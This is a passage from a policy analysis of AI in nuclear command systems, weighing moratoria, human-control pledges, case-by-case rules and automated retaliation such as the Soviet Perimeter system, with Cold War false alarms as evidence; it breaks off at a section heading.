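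According to the Future of Life Institute's framework, the side with faster analysis gains time to think, but if both sides speed up, neither gains an advantage and each may hand more decisions to software. Chaudhry and Klein call the worst outcome "artificial escalation", in which each side's AI reacts to moves by the other side's AI and the conflict grows with less and less human judgement.

There is less evidence of a race within nuclear command itself. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, says that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI there, whereas Scharre and Depp think the Pentagon gives nuclear uses lower priority than others. Saltini acknowledged in 2023 that some experts saw AI entering nuclear systems more slowly than other parts of the military. If they are right, a pause is less urgent, but governments would also give up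 less by accepting one, because they were in no hurry to install the equipment.

The proposals contain little about the drawbacks of a delay. Supporters have to argue that deterrence depends mainly on forces that can survive an attack, and that existing warning systems are good enough to keep using. Britain always has at least one missile submarine on patrol, which could retaliate with or without the latest warning software. French planning provides for operating without AI in extreme situations, according to Saltini's report. A moratorium on neural networks would also leave the older rule-based software in place.

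A moratorium would burden some states more than others. A government that plans to launch on warning has more to gain from faster detection than one that is willing to absorb a first strike. According to the Future of Life Institute's framework, China relies on mobile land-based launchers, while the other four depend much more on submarines. If better surveillance made those launchers easier to find, China might value early warning more. Britain and France would therefore lose the least by waiting, and the United States could probably accept the disadvantage, but a state that doubts its forces would survive has good reason to object. Even a secure state would forgo any improvement that AI could bring to existing warning systems, which have already produced false alarms.

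### Why one state might go first

Chaudhry and Klein argue that American limits would send "crucial signals to geopolitical adversaries", and that Washington should lead on international standards by adopting best practice itself. A moratorium could give other states a model to copy. Saltini cites the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992 as a precedent and says it helped bring about US support for a treaty banning tests.

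A more recent example is the American pledge not to conduct tests that destroy satellites with missiles. Project Ploughshares' *Ready for lift-off* lists eight countries that joined it: Canada, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland and Australia. One government's wording can evidently spread to others, but none of the eight was a rival of the United States, so the example does not establish that Russia or China would follow a moratorium on AI.

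### When the moratorium would end

Saltini's commentary gives three conditions for ending the moratorium. Saltini first proposes that it last until neural networks are fully explainable and their limitations are solved. Later in the commentary, the condition is that states have explored and reduced the risks and introduced formal regulations. By the end, it is that there are robust criteria for deploying the networks, or that the models have become substantially more interpretable and reliable. In her November report, the condition is that models be "entirely interpretable", but in the European Leadership Network's online summary of that report, it is only an agreed risk framework.

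These conditions could lead to pauses of very different lengths. Governments might agree on a risk framework within a few years without understanding the models any better, while engineers might never fully explain a large network.

It is also unclear what would count as an explanation. Engineers might want an account of every step in the computation, while a warning officer needs to know why the network indicates that an attack is under way. On Bruce Blair's schedule, the officer's team has to rate the threat by the fourth minute. An explanation that took specialists a week to produce would come too late for the officer, though it would help an inquiry after an accident.

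Reliability is easier to define but very hard to demonstrate. Suppose a government wanted 95% confidence that its network would raise a false attack warning less than once a century. If false warnings came at random at a constant average rate of one per century, the chance of seeing none in *T* years would be e^(−*T*/100). That chance falls to 5% when *T* is about 300, so the government would need roughly 300 years of operation without a false warning. It could simulate those years, but only by relying on the artificial data that caused the concern.

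A more practical condition would compare the network with the system already in use. Both could process live data for several years, with the network's results withheld from officers on duty, and the government could then count each system's errors. A moratorium on integration would allow such a trial, though the trial would show little about how the network would perform in an actual nuclear attack.

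Requiring models to be "entirely interpretable" would, if taken literally, turn the moratorium into a ban on the most capable models, since Saltini says models tend to become less transparent as they perform better. She replies that the moratorium is "not just about pausing", because it gives states time to assess the technology and agree on methods of control. Proponents can add that if nobody can show a model to be safe after that work, states should keep it out of nuclear command, even if that amounts to a ban.

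That is a reasonable defence of an indefinite limit, but a government that wants one should say so. A supposedly temporary pause gives rivals a reason to prepare for its end. RSIS (2024) raises this problem for moratoria in general, noting that a state could secretly develop the capability it had promised not to test, intending to revoke the promise later. It also argues that a moratorium becomes more valuable the longer states keep to it.

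A state that declares a unilateral moratorium also decides when the condition for ending it has been met, so a loose condition would let it end the moratorium whenever it liked. It could make the promise more definite by setting a fixed term and publishing in advance the tests a system would have to pass.

Kimball's firebreaks need no end date, since keeping warning software physically separate from launch authority makes sense however good the software becomes. Saltini's 2025 brief also moves away from a moratorium, proposing thresholds for using AI based on the principle that an AI failure must never lead to catastrophe. An opaque network could meet that standard if an independent system would catch its mistakes, so some uses could go ahead before full interpretability is achieved. The standard would be much harder to meet for AI that advises a president on how to respond, because there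 may be only a few minutes, and no independent check, between the advice and the order.

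## The case for promising human control and permitting AI elsewhere

A government could limit AI in nuclear command without declaring a moratorium. It would promise that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, then judge every other use of AI in NC3 on its own risks and benefits. It might quickly approve software that predicts when a missile part will fail, but never approve software that recommends a nuclear response.

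Depp and Scharre (2024) take this middle view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, arguing that the United States should keep its human-control pledge, explain what the pledge requires, and use AI where it would reduce nuclear risk. In War on the Rocks in June 2026, they called China's agreement to human control a valuable first step and said that much work remained.

### What the pledge would prevent

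The worst outcome is a launch that no person ordered. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, sorts possible uses of AI by risk and rejects automated retaliation as "highly risky".

Governments have had reasons to come close to automating nuclear launch. Depp and Scharre describe Perimeter, a Soviet system whose sensors look for evidence of a nuclear attack. If the sensors detect an attack while the system is active, it waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. The Soviet Union wanted to relieve its leaders of the pressure to launch in haste, since retaliation would follow even if they died. Some American analysts have proposed a similar system for the United States.

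Russia could argue that Perimeter complies with a promise of human control because an officer reportedly still takes the last step. Depp and Scharre think current US policy already forbids such a system, but they want the US government to reject it explicitly.

Depp and Scharre find a similar gap in the treatment of drones. Launching a nuclear missile is a decision to use it, whereas a commander could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol without having decided on a strike. The weapon's safety would then depend on the drone's software and radio links. In 2011 a secret American RQ-170 drone ended up in Iranian hands after its operators lost contact with it. Depp and Scharre therefore want a separate promise to keep nuclear weapons off drones designed to return.

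### Why states might accept it

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended the pledge in 2021 partly because it would not require a change in American policy, which already required the president's explicit authorisation to use nuclear weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that stating this policy publicly could ease rivals' fears of a surprise attack launched by AI and encourage them to make the same promise.

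The commission assumes that a state would rather not build a dangerous system if it is confident that its rivals will also abstain. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and in such a game a believable promise can help. The commission calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each side does better by building the system whatever the other does, so reassurance changes nothing. As an exception, it notes that a leader who trusts machines more than officers to carry out a launch order has a reason to automate that no rival's promise would remove.

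In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford, a former US State Department official, says the Biden-Xi statement addressed only "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to hand over launch decisions anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* agrees that delegation is unlikely but warns that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a war. The interest in dead-hand systems suggests that the human-control pledge does exclude something a government might one day want, though it would change little about the systems governments are buying now.

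Supporters of this approach prefer a narrow promise because they expect states to evade a broad one. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, NSCAI opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". Yet it wanted both countries to promise human control of nuclear weapons. These positions are consistent if a state is more likely to keep a promise that requires it to give up little.

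A broad promise would also be hard to keep. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, points out in *A Commonsense Approach to Understanding Costs and Benefits* (2025) that staff in nuclear command almost certainly write reports on word processors that use AI to suggest the next word. A state that renounced all AI in NC3 would have to remove such tools, break its promise in trivial ways, or list so many exceptions that rivals could not tell what it had given up.

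### Judging the other uses

Some uses the pledge permits might prevent errors. NSCAI wanted AI to help combine data from several sensors, so that one sensor could confirm or discredit another's detection. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. She adds that other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or recognise when a sensor was failing. These benefits are plausible, but Agahi reports no test results for them. She also cautions that software good at detecting launches may lack the political context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

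AI could also strengthen human control directly. The United States continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as money troubles or substance misuse. Lin suggests AI could flag cases for human review, or help confirm people's identities at secure sites from the way they walk.

Lin offers six tests for deciding which uses are less risky:

1. Mistakes would have minor consequences.
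2. Businesses are already pursuing something similar.
3. People have time to review the output.
4. They can compare the output with a known truth.
5. The rest of the system works without the AI.
6. Something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

Predictive maintenance does well on all six. The threat-rating network from the STRATCOM example does badly on the first and third, because officers have only minutes. On the fourth, engineers could check its record on ordinary launches but not on a nuclear attack. Its results on the last two would depend on how STRATCOM installed it. If officers kept their existing displays and radar could still correct a false alarm before any launch order, the network would be much safer than if it replaced the displays.

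Lin does not weight the tests, and he suggests that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. But a system that met five might still contribute to a nuclear war if nothing could contain its failure, so making the sixth test compulsory would be safer for any high-stakes use. That would bring Lin's approach close to Saltini's principle that an AI failure must never lead to catastrophe.

### A free decision on a filtered picture

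The main objection to this view is that a person can hold formal authority over nuclear weapons while software shapes everything they see. Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, worries as much about systems outside nuclear command as those within it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary intelligence and military networks feed into them. A model that sorts drone footage for a conventional war could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing that AI was involved. Kimball calls the human in the loop "necessary" but "clearly insufficient", and in a later editorial he warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses written by algorithms that leave out more creative options.

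Lin accepts much of this. He imagines a system with no people between the sensors and the national leader, who receives a confident recommendation. This arrangement "technically satisfies" a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the leader has no other information with which to judge the recommendation.

A less extreme case is a better test of the pledges. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war. In one hour, one side's satellites and intelligence agencies produce 5,000 reports about the other's missile forces. A model discards all but 200. A second model ranks those and passes the top 20 to a language model, which summarises them on one page. The reports show crews fuelling missiles at two bases, and the summary describes the enemy as "preparing to launch". Another model lists three possible responses, the first of which is a limited nuclear strike on the bases.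 An officer reads the page and briefs the president, who questions advisers for an hour and orders the strike. One of the 4,800 discarded reports showed that, months earlier, the enemy had scheduled a fuelling drill at those bases.

Nobody rushed the president, and no machine gave an order. More time would not have helped, because the advisers had all read the same page. The table applies each existing wording to this case, as if the government concerned had acted this way. The Arms Control Association compiled the wordings, but the verdicts are interpretations.

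| Form of words | Breached? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| British strategy, 2022: political control of the weapons | No | A political leader gave the order |
| US-British-French paper, 2022, repeated in the Seoul Blueprint: human control and involvement in critical actions | Arguably | No person took part in discarding the reports |
| US posture review, 2022: human in the loop for critical actions | Arguably | Nobody authorised the discards |
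| US report, 2026: human in the loop for informing and executing | Probably not | An officer read the summary and passed it on |
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024: control over the decision to use | No | The president decided |
| Section 1638: positive human actions in execution | No | People carried out the order |
| Chinese white paper, 2025: ultimate human responsibility | No | The leader remained responsible |
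| Indian statement, February 2026: decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Probably not | Discarding a report is hardly such a decision |
| Russian report, 2026: human judgement plays a decisive role | Unclear | The leader's judgement was decisive but rested on the software's page |
| Pakistani statement: meaningful human control | Unclear | Pakistan did not define "meaningful" |

Only the two 2022 texts that cover "critical" actions give a critic much basis for objecting, and even under those, a government could reply that the officer who read the summary supplied the human involvement.

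According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), the phrase historically meant that people did more than decide on launch. They also verified and analysed information from the command system and dealt with technical problems. The officer in the example did none of the checking.

The objection applies even if leaders do not trust machines blindly. In a tabletop exercise described in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), players had more confidence in human advice than in machine advice. That scepticism would not protect a president who heard the software's conclusion from an officer and mistook it for the officer's own.

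### From a promise to operating rules

Supporters of the middle view can answer that the pledge is only a starting point. Depp and Scharre themselves write that having humans in the loop "will not be enough", and they want the Pentagon to decide what the phrase means for equipment, training and procedure.

Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should extend its existing requirement for two independent kinds of sensor by also requiring two AI systems, built with different algorithms and trained on different data. The benefit would depend on how independent the systems' errors were. Suppose each system wrongly reports an attack in one test out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one test out of a million. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the chance rises to 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about one in 10,000. Two networks trained on similar simulations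 of nuclear war could easily share errors.

The second source also has to bypass any shared point of failure. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then produced the signals of a realistic attack. To recognize the false alarm, somebody had to look beyond the computer's data. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged the attack real.

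Corroboration would not have saved the president in the example, because the missiles really were being fuelled, but a rule about how software presents its findings might have. Depp and Scharre use the same contrast between "fueling" and "preparing to launch" to show how wording affects judgement. The first describes what the software detected and might prompt an analyst to look further, while the second is a conclusion about intent. A command could require software to report only detections and leave the conclusions to named officers. It could also have a separate team search the discarded reports for evidence against the leading interpretation, since nobody could read all 5,000 in an hour.

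Testing standards would help most where engineers know the right answer. To test a filter that sorts incoming reports, they could plant reports of known importance and count how many it wrongly discarded. They could not test a judgement about an enemy's intentions in the same way, and Lin considers such tasks poorly suited to AI. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) want safety standards and reliability testing to support any principle of human control. Somebody in authority would also have to understand the results. In the study by Wehsener and colleagues, policymakers were too unfamiliar with AI to identify ways to evaluate it.

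Another rule would separate warning software from launch systems. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* proposes requiring a person to carry the warning system's output to the system that authorises nuclear use. In the example, however, an officer carried the page to the president with the error still in it. Separation protects much better against an unauthorised launch than against a launch ordered on false information.

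National fail-safe reviews could cover the software that these rules miss. In these reviews, a government searches its own nuclear forces and command systems for ways an accident, a cyberattack or bad information could lead to a mistaken launch. Shanahan calls for studies of this kind, though he does not use the term. Reviewers would trace AI's influence through conventional and intelligence systems as well as NC3, rank the effects from most likely to most dangerous, and brief senior leaders on them. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would test the findings. Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options, so the president in the example would have known whether a person or an AI wrote the page.

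Officers also need a task beyond monitoring the software. Depp and Scharre think it is unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly catch its mistake. They cite the crashes of Air France 447 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners as warnings about how people and automation interact. A command could require officers to record their own threat rating before they see the software's.

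### What this view concedes

Case-by-case judgement, if applied strictly, would keep some AI out of nuclear command for now. A language model that recommends a nuclear response in a crisis fails Lin's tests on stakes, time for review and known truth. Shanahan, who does not want to halt the adoption of AI, wrote in September 2025 that language models were too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He gave no test results, and models have changed since. He also accepts that careful study might justify outright prohibitions. For these uses, the middle view and Saltini's moratorium would have much the same effect.

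When nobody knows how safe a system is, a moratorium keeps it out until someone shows that it is safe enough. The middle view leaves the decision to the government, which may rely on the judgement of the same military that wants the system. Depp and Scharre see the Pentagon's ability to revise its guidance as technology improves as an advantage. Kimball considers "changeable national policies" inadequate and wants legislation, independent audits and regular reports to an international group of experts, though it is disputed how much outsiders could check.

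Congress has legislated on human control before. In the 1980s it required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences. A bill introduced in April 2023 would have denied funds to any system that launched nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control". Such a law would keep the promise in force after a change of president, but the operating rules would still have to define "meaningful".

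Supporters of a moratorium can also object that governments are adopting AI before agreeing on rules for it. A government that took the middle view seriously could refuse new AI for early warning and decision support until it had written its own rules and tested the systems against them. That would amount to a short moratorium on the uses that worry Saltini most.

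## The case against declared limits on AI in nuclear command systems

Opponents of declared limits argue that nuclear command needs AI, that a unilateral limit restrains only the state that keeps its word, and that automatic retaliation would deter attackers better than a president with a few minutes to decide. People who accept one of these arguments often reject another. General Anthony Cotton, for example, who led STRATCOM before Richard Correll, wanted AI to help modernise nuclear command. But he also said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, "Nor would we ever have a WOPR in STRATCOM headquarters," referring to the computer that controls American missiles in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

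### The need for AI

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), by a former space policy adviser at the Pentagon, makes a detailed case for modernisation. It describes an American system with a 1960s architecture and many analog components, designed with a Soviet attack in mind. The system now has to cope with a growing Chinese arsenal, hypersonic weapons, and Russian and Chinese weapons that threaten satellites. Its designers never planned for events such as Israel's interception of Houthi missiles in space or large conventional clashes between India and Pakistan.

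In August 2024 Cotton told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance data (The Washington Times, 2024). At a conference that October he called for AI in the modernisation of NC3, which he said must be secure and redundant enough to work in both conventional and nuclear conflicts (Breaking Defense, 2024). 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quotes him as saying at the same conference that the command was developing "human led" decision-support tools for "complex, time sensitive scenarios".

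Cotton went further in a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes. He saw opportunities to move towards adopting machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture", and he repeated the American promise to keep a human in the loop. His statement plainly concerns nuclear systems, whereas Correll did not identify the systems in later testimony about AI at STRATCOM.

Better software might also give leaders more time. If it cut two minutes from the threat assessment on Bruce Blair's schedule without making the assessment less sound, and the emergency conference began at once, the president might have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But software cannot bring a missile within range of the ground radars any sooner, so much of the extra time would pass while only satellites had seen the attack.

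Hays lists several other benefits. AI could help distinguish a missile from space debris or reflected sunlight, and the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories from clutter. If an enemy jammed a communications link, software could reroute messages faster than staff could. After an attack, AI could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate which forces had survived. A president who expected to have that estimate later would have less reason to launch before the first warheads landed.

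Yet Hays is a cautious advocate. He wants designers to put resilience ahead of speed, because faster processing could bypass the second sensor that should confirm a warning. He cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when people have too little time. He rates some uses as high risk, including automated threat assessment by opaque models and crisis advice that leaders under pressure treat as authoritative. He rates even software that reroutes communications as medium risk, because it might cut a key decision-maker out of a conference.

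Hays suggests demanding safeguards, including three independent AI systems, with one in daily use and two kept isolated to provide second opinions during an alert. A new national authority would certify any AI for NC3 and recertify it whenever the model or its working conditions changed substantially. He says no such body exists. Following his advice would therefore delay some of the uses he finds promising. He does not oppose declared limits, and wants Washington to seek agreements with other nuclear powers, especially China and Russia, on limits to AI in NC3.

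Supporters of a moratorium can also point out that older automated systems handled more data than people could manage unaided, without machine learning in the modern sense. In the 1950s, the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data and guide interceptors. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, designed in the same decade, filtered cluttered radar returns automatically. By the 1970s, warning satellites could recognise the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust. A government could replace ageing processors, radios and displays, and write better rule-based software, while keeping neural networks out.

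That answer works less well for newer problems. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path, which programmers can describe in rules, but a glide vehicle can manoeuvre, which makes its path harder to describe. Rules are also poorly suited to finding connections among thousands of intelligence reports in different formats. A moratorium would mean losing useful capability in these areas, although intelligence agencies do much of the work on those reports, and a moratorium confined to NC3 would not cover them. The size of the loss depends on how far trained networks outperform good rule-based software on the same warning data, and there is little public evidence about that.

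### A limit that binds only the honest

One argument against declared limits is that they are worst for the state most likely to keep them, because breaches by other states are hard to detect. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether a neural network in a bunker is rating data from warning sensors. If the United States and Russia both promised to keep such networks out of their nuclear command systems, American legislators, auditors and journalists might expose a breach by their own government, while a Russian breach could stay secret for years. Russia would then have any advantage the software provided, and the United States might find out only during a war.

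The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came close to this argument when it dismissed Russian and Chinese promises about autonomous weapons as probably empty. India has made a related objection to moratoria on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Its delegate called them "voluntary, reversible, and not verifiable", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. India prefers a treaty that others could check. But in the same speech, the delegate said India maintains a unilateral moratorium on nuclear explosive testing. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, so that promise is much easier to check than one about software.

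The nuclear-armed states that explained their opposition to General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in NC3, gave other reasons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also made on behalf of the United Kingdom and the United States, says that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications and repeats the three governments' 2022 commitment to human control. It does not mention rivals cheating on a pledge about AI, so the three governments' stated objection is closer to Cotton's case for AI than to the fear of being deceived.

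Russia's delegate called such initiatives "clearly premature", according to the English version in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. He said that states had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and that without agreed language any commitments would "inevitably be speculative in nature". Russia also opposed separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider subject of strategic stability, and wanted the discussion held mainly among nuclear-armed states. Russia did not mention cheating either, although a promise with undefined terms would be easy to evade.

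Australia and Switzerland voted for the resolution but shared the concern about balance, and wanted more recognition that AI might reduce nuclear risks. Switzerland also thought that one paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. India, which abstained, said that AI could improve NC3 and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

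The United States has expressed the fear of outside control in two statements, neither of which mentions nuclear command. The first concerns a different resolution, on military AI in general. Reaching Critical Will records that the United States voted for that resolution in 2024 but opposed it in 2025. The American *Explanation of vote* warns of a global regime that would impose "centralized control" over AI and American forces, and calls any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) also rejects international control, and claims that AI will improve stability and increase confidence in arms control agreements.

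Opponents of a moratorium could still extend the argument to nuclear command. Once a government makes a promise, other states can quote it and ask for more. Resolution 80/23, for instance, noted the narrow Biden-Xi affirmation, then demanded human control of the whole command system. A government that declared a five-year moratorium might face similar demands to make it permanent or to admit inspectors.

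So far, these demands have had little force. Resolution 80/23 is not binding and leaves reporting voluntary. According to Reaching Critical Will, the general resolution provided for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, which does not restrict any country's armed forces. A government that fears a global regime also has some reason to prefer a unilateral declaration, whose terms it controls, to a treaty.

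Washington could attach conditions to its pledge to limit the danger of being exploited. It might keep neural networks out of early warning and decision support for two years, and renew the pledge only if Russia and China made matching ones. It could also reserve the right to end the pledge at once if it discovered a violation. Engineers could keep testing the software outside the operational system during the pledge. If the rivals refused, the United States would have delayed deployment by two years.

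Such a condition would not solve the problem of secrecy. Russia could make the matching promise and break it, and the United States would renew its pledge without knowing. States have cheated on arms commitments before, so the concern is reasonable.

The harm to the honest state would depend on what the hidden software does. If a secret Russian network produced fewer false alarms than the system it replaced, Americans would be safer too. More false alarms would put Americans in greater danger, but installing equally unreliable software of their own would not protect them. Cheating would do more harm if the software helped Russia plan a first strike or find American forces, but the search for those forces would take place largely in intelligence systems that a moratorium on NC3 would not cover.

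Britain, France and the United States already accept some unilateral restraint. In their joint explanation of vote, they reaffirm their voluntary moratoria on making fissile material for weapons and complain that one nuclear-weapon state, evidently China, has not declared one. They can forgo production because they have large stocks. Governments would find a moratorium on AI harder to accept if they believed the technology was essential, so their willingness to declare one before others do depends partly on whether Cotton is right that it is needed.

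### Automatic retaliation as a deterrent

In a decapitation strike, an attacker tries to kill a country's leaders and cut its communications before anyone can order retaliation. The attacker would have much less to gain if retaliation would follow anyway. Advocates of automated retaliation conclude that a machine could strengthen deterrence by making the response more certain.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to deal with this threat. Secrecy makes some details uncertain, but David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), along with other accounts, describes roughly the following sequence:

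1. During a crisis, senior leaders activate the system, which otherwise remains dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shock.
3. The system checks whether its links to the high command still work.
4. If it has detected explosions and lost contact with the high command, launch authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
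5. The officers launch command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

In most accounts, people stood between the sensors and the launch. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of the system and rejected it. How much choice the duty officers had is less certain, because they were reportedly instructed to launch once the conditions were met. An officer might have refused, but the system's designers assumed that officers would obey.

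Moscow kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. Its main benefit was probably to reduce the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch in haste. A publicly announced system might also deter attackers. Researchers have used survey experiments to study how people respond to automated threats.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 War on the Rocks article, the American nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and give the order. They proposed an American AI system that would detect the attack, decide on the response and direct the nuclear forces, using responses chosen in advance.

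This goes further than Perimeter, the Soviet system, which waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact and then gives the decision to an officer. A system meant to respond in a shrinking amount of time would presumably have to act on warning data, before any warhead had exploded. That would expose it to the kind of false alarm that Perimeter's sensors should rule out. A false alarm could also be impossible to correct because, as Hays notes, the United States cannot disable its land-based missiles after launch.

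Under Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 design, the president would approve the rules before a crisis, and the machine would apply them during it. That preserves some political control, but it does not keep a human in the loop in the usual sense, because nobody would authorise the launch based on the facts of the actual attack. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review moved American policy away from their proposal by promising a human in the loop for all critical actions. Lowther and McGiffin returned to the idea in 2024 in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. To comply with the 2022 pledge, an American dead hand would need a person to approve each launch, which would give up some of the speed that motivated the proposal.

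Submarines offer another guarantee of retaliation, because an attacker that destroyed Washington, the missile silos and the bomber bases would still have to fear the submarines at sea. Hays calls them the most survivable second-strike force but notes that they face persistent communication problems in combat. A submarine is a weaker deterrent if it never receives its orders, and Lowther and McGiffin are worried about the survival of command as well as weapons.

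Governments can prepare for the loss of their leaders in an attack without letting a machine decide whether to retaliate. The United States has airborne command posts, relay aircraft and a legal line of succession to the presidency. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. These arrangements may be slow, but a hidden submarine can wait for hours or days. The case for automatic retaliation is stronger for a state such as North Korea, which lacks a comparable submarine force and might lose its leaders and most of its weapons in one attack.

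### Which pledge each objection affects

Some of these objections apply only to a moratorium, and others would also count against a promise of human control.

| Objection | Human-control pledge | Moratorium on AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Modernisation needs AI | Little force, because people can use AI and still decide | Full force |
| Rivals can cheat unseen | Applies, but the honest state usually gives up little | Applies, with a higher cost if AI proves useful |
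| A pledge may lead to outside control | Applies | Applies |
| States have not agreed on definitions | Applies to "human control" | Applies to "AI" and to the boundary of NC3 |
| Automatic retaliation deters attacks | Full force if no person authorises the launch | Applies only if the system uses the AI that the moratorium covers |

The modernisation argument would count against a human-control pledge only if a government read the pledge strictly. A strict reading of the three-power promise of 2022, for instance, might require an officer to check a threat rating that software could produce faster on its own. Cotton evidently saw no conflict, since he called for AI and repeated the promise in the same statement.

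By contrast, a human-control pledge would forbid fully automated retaliation regardless of the software used, but a moratorium on neural networks would not. A state that declared only the moratorium could build a system like Perimeter from ordinary sensors and fixed rules, remove the duty officers, and so make possible a launch that no living person had ordered.

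## Whether AI in nuclear command raises or lowers the risk of war

No publicly known false alarm of a nuclear attack came from a neural network, so the evidence about AI in nuclear command is indirect. It comes from Cold War false alarms, experiments on how people respond to machines, and simulated crises in which language models play national leaders. Expert opinion is more settled than this evidence justifies. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites a survey of 85 experts in which a large majority thought emerging technologies such as AI increased the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

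### Four false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland indicated a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Its signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. The station explained the mistake before NORAD told the president, according to the Russian news site RTVI, which summarises an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. Eric Schlosser writes in his history *Command and Control* (2013) that NORAD's deputy commander also asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York, which made an attack on the United States unlikely. Preventing the false alarm would not have required AI, since a simple software rule for rejecting very distant echoes would have been enough.

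The alarm of 9 November 1979 began when someone loaded a training tape into an operational warning computer. Screens in several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him aboard. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a missile. Better software would probably have raised the same alarm, as Lin argues.

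On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines and then more than 200. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's sensors showed nothing. The fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's warning messages to other headquarters. The chip inserted stray digits where the messages should have reported zero missiles. Ordinary error-checking software would have caught the fault, but a neural network reading satellite data would have made no difference, because the error was in the messages and not in the sensor data.

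Better image analysis might have prevented the false alarm of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite warning system reported sunlight reflected from high clouds as the launch of five American missiles. A network trained on many examples of sunlit clouds could have learned to ignore them, but the satellite system was new and its engineers had few such examples. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, used his knowledge of strategy rather than the satellite data to judge that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Programmers could write a rule that a real attack must be large, but an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it.

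It is uncertain how close the world came to war that night. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported an attack, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz say only that they could have. Soviet leaders might have waited for confirmation from their ground radars, which would have detected nothing.

People resolved all four alarms using information that did not come from the faulty equipment. That supports keeping independent human checks, although a person caused the 1979 alarm. The sample is also biased because it includes only alarms that governments disclosed and people corrected in time, so it does not show how often a human check would fail.

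VRYAN, a less familiar Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike, is a closer precedent for AI that advises leaders. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing an American intelligence review from 1990, write that this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983. That year, Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. No instrument could have shown that VRYAN was wrong about American intentions, whereas a satellite station can report that it detects no missiles.

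### Why most alarms would still be false

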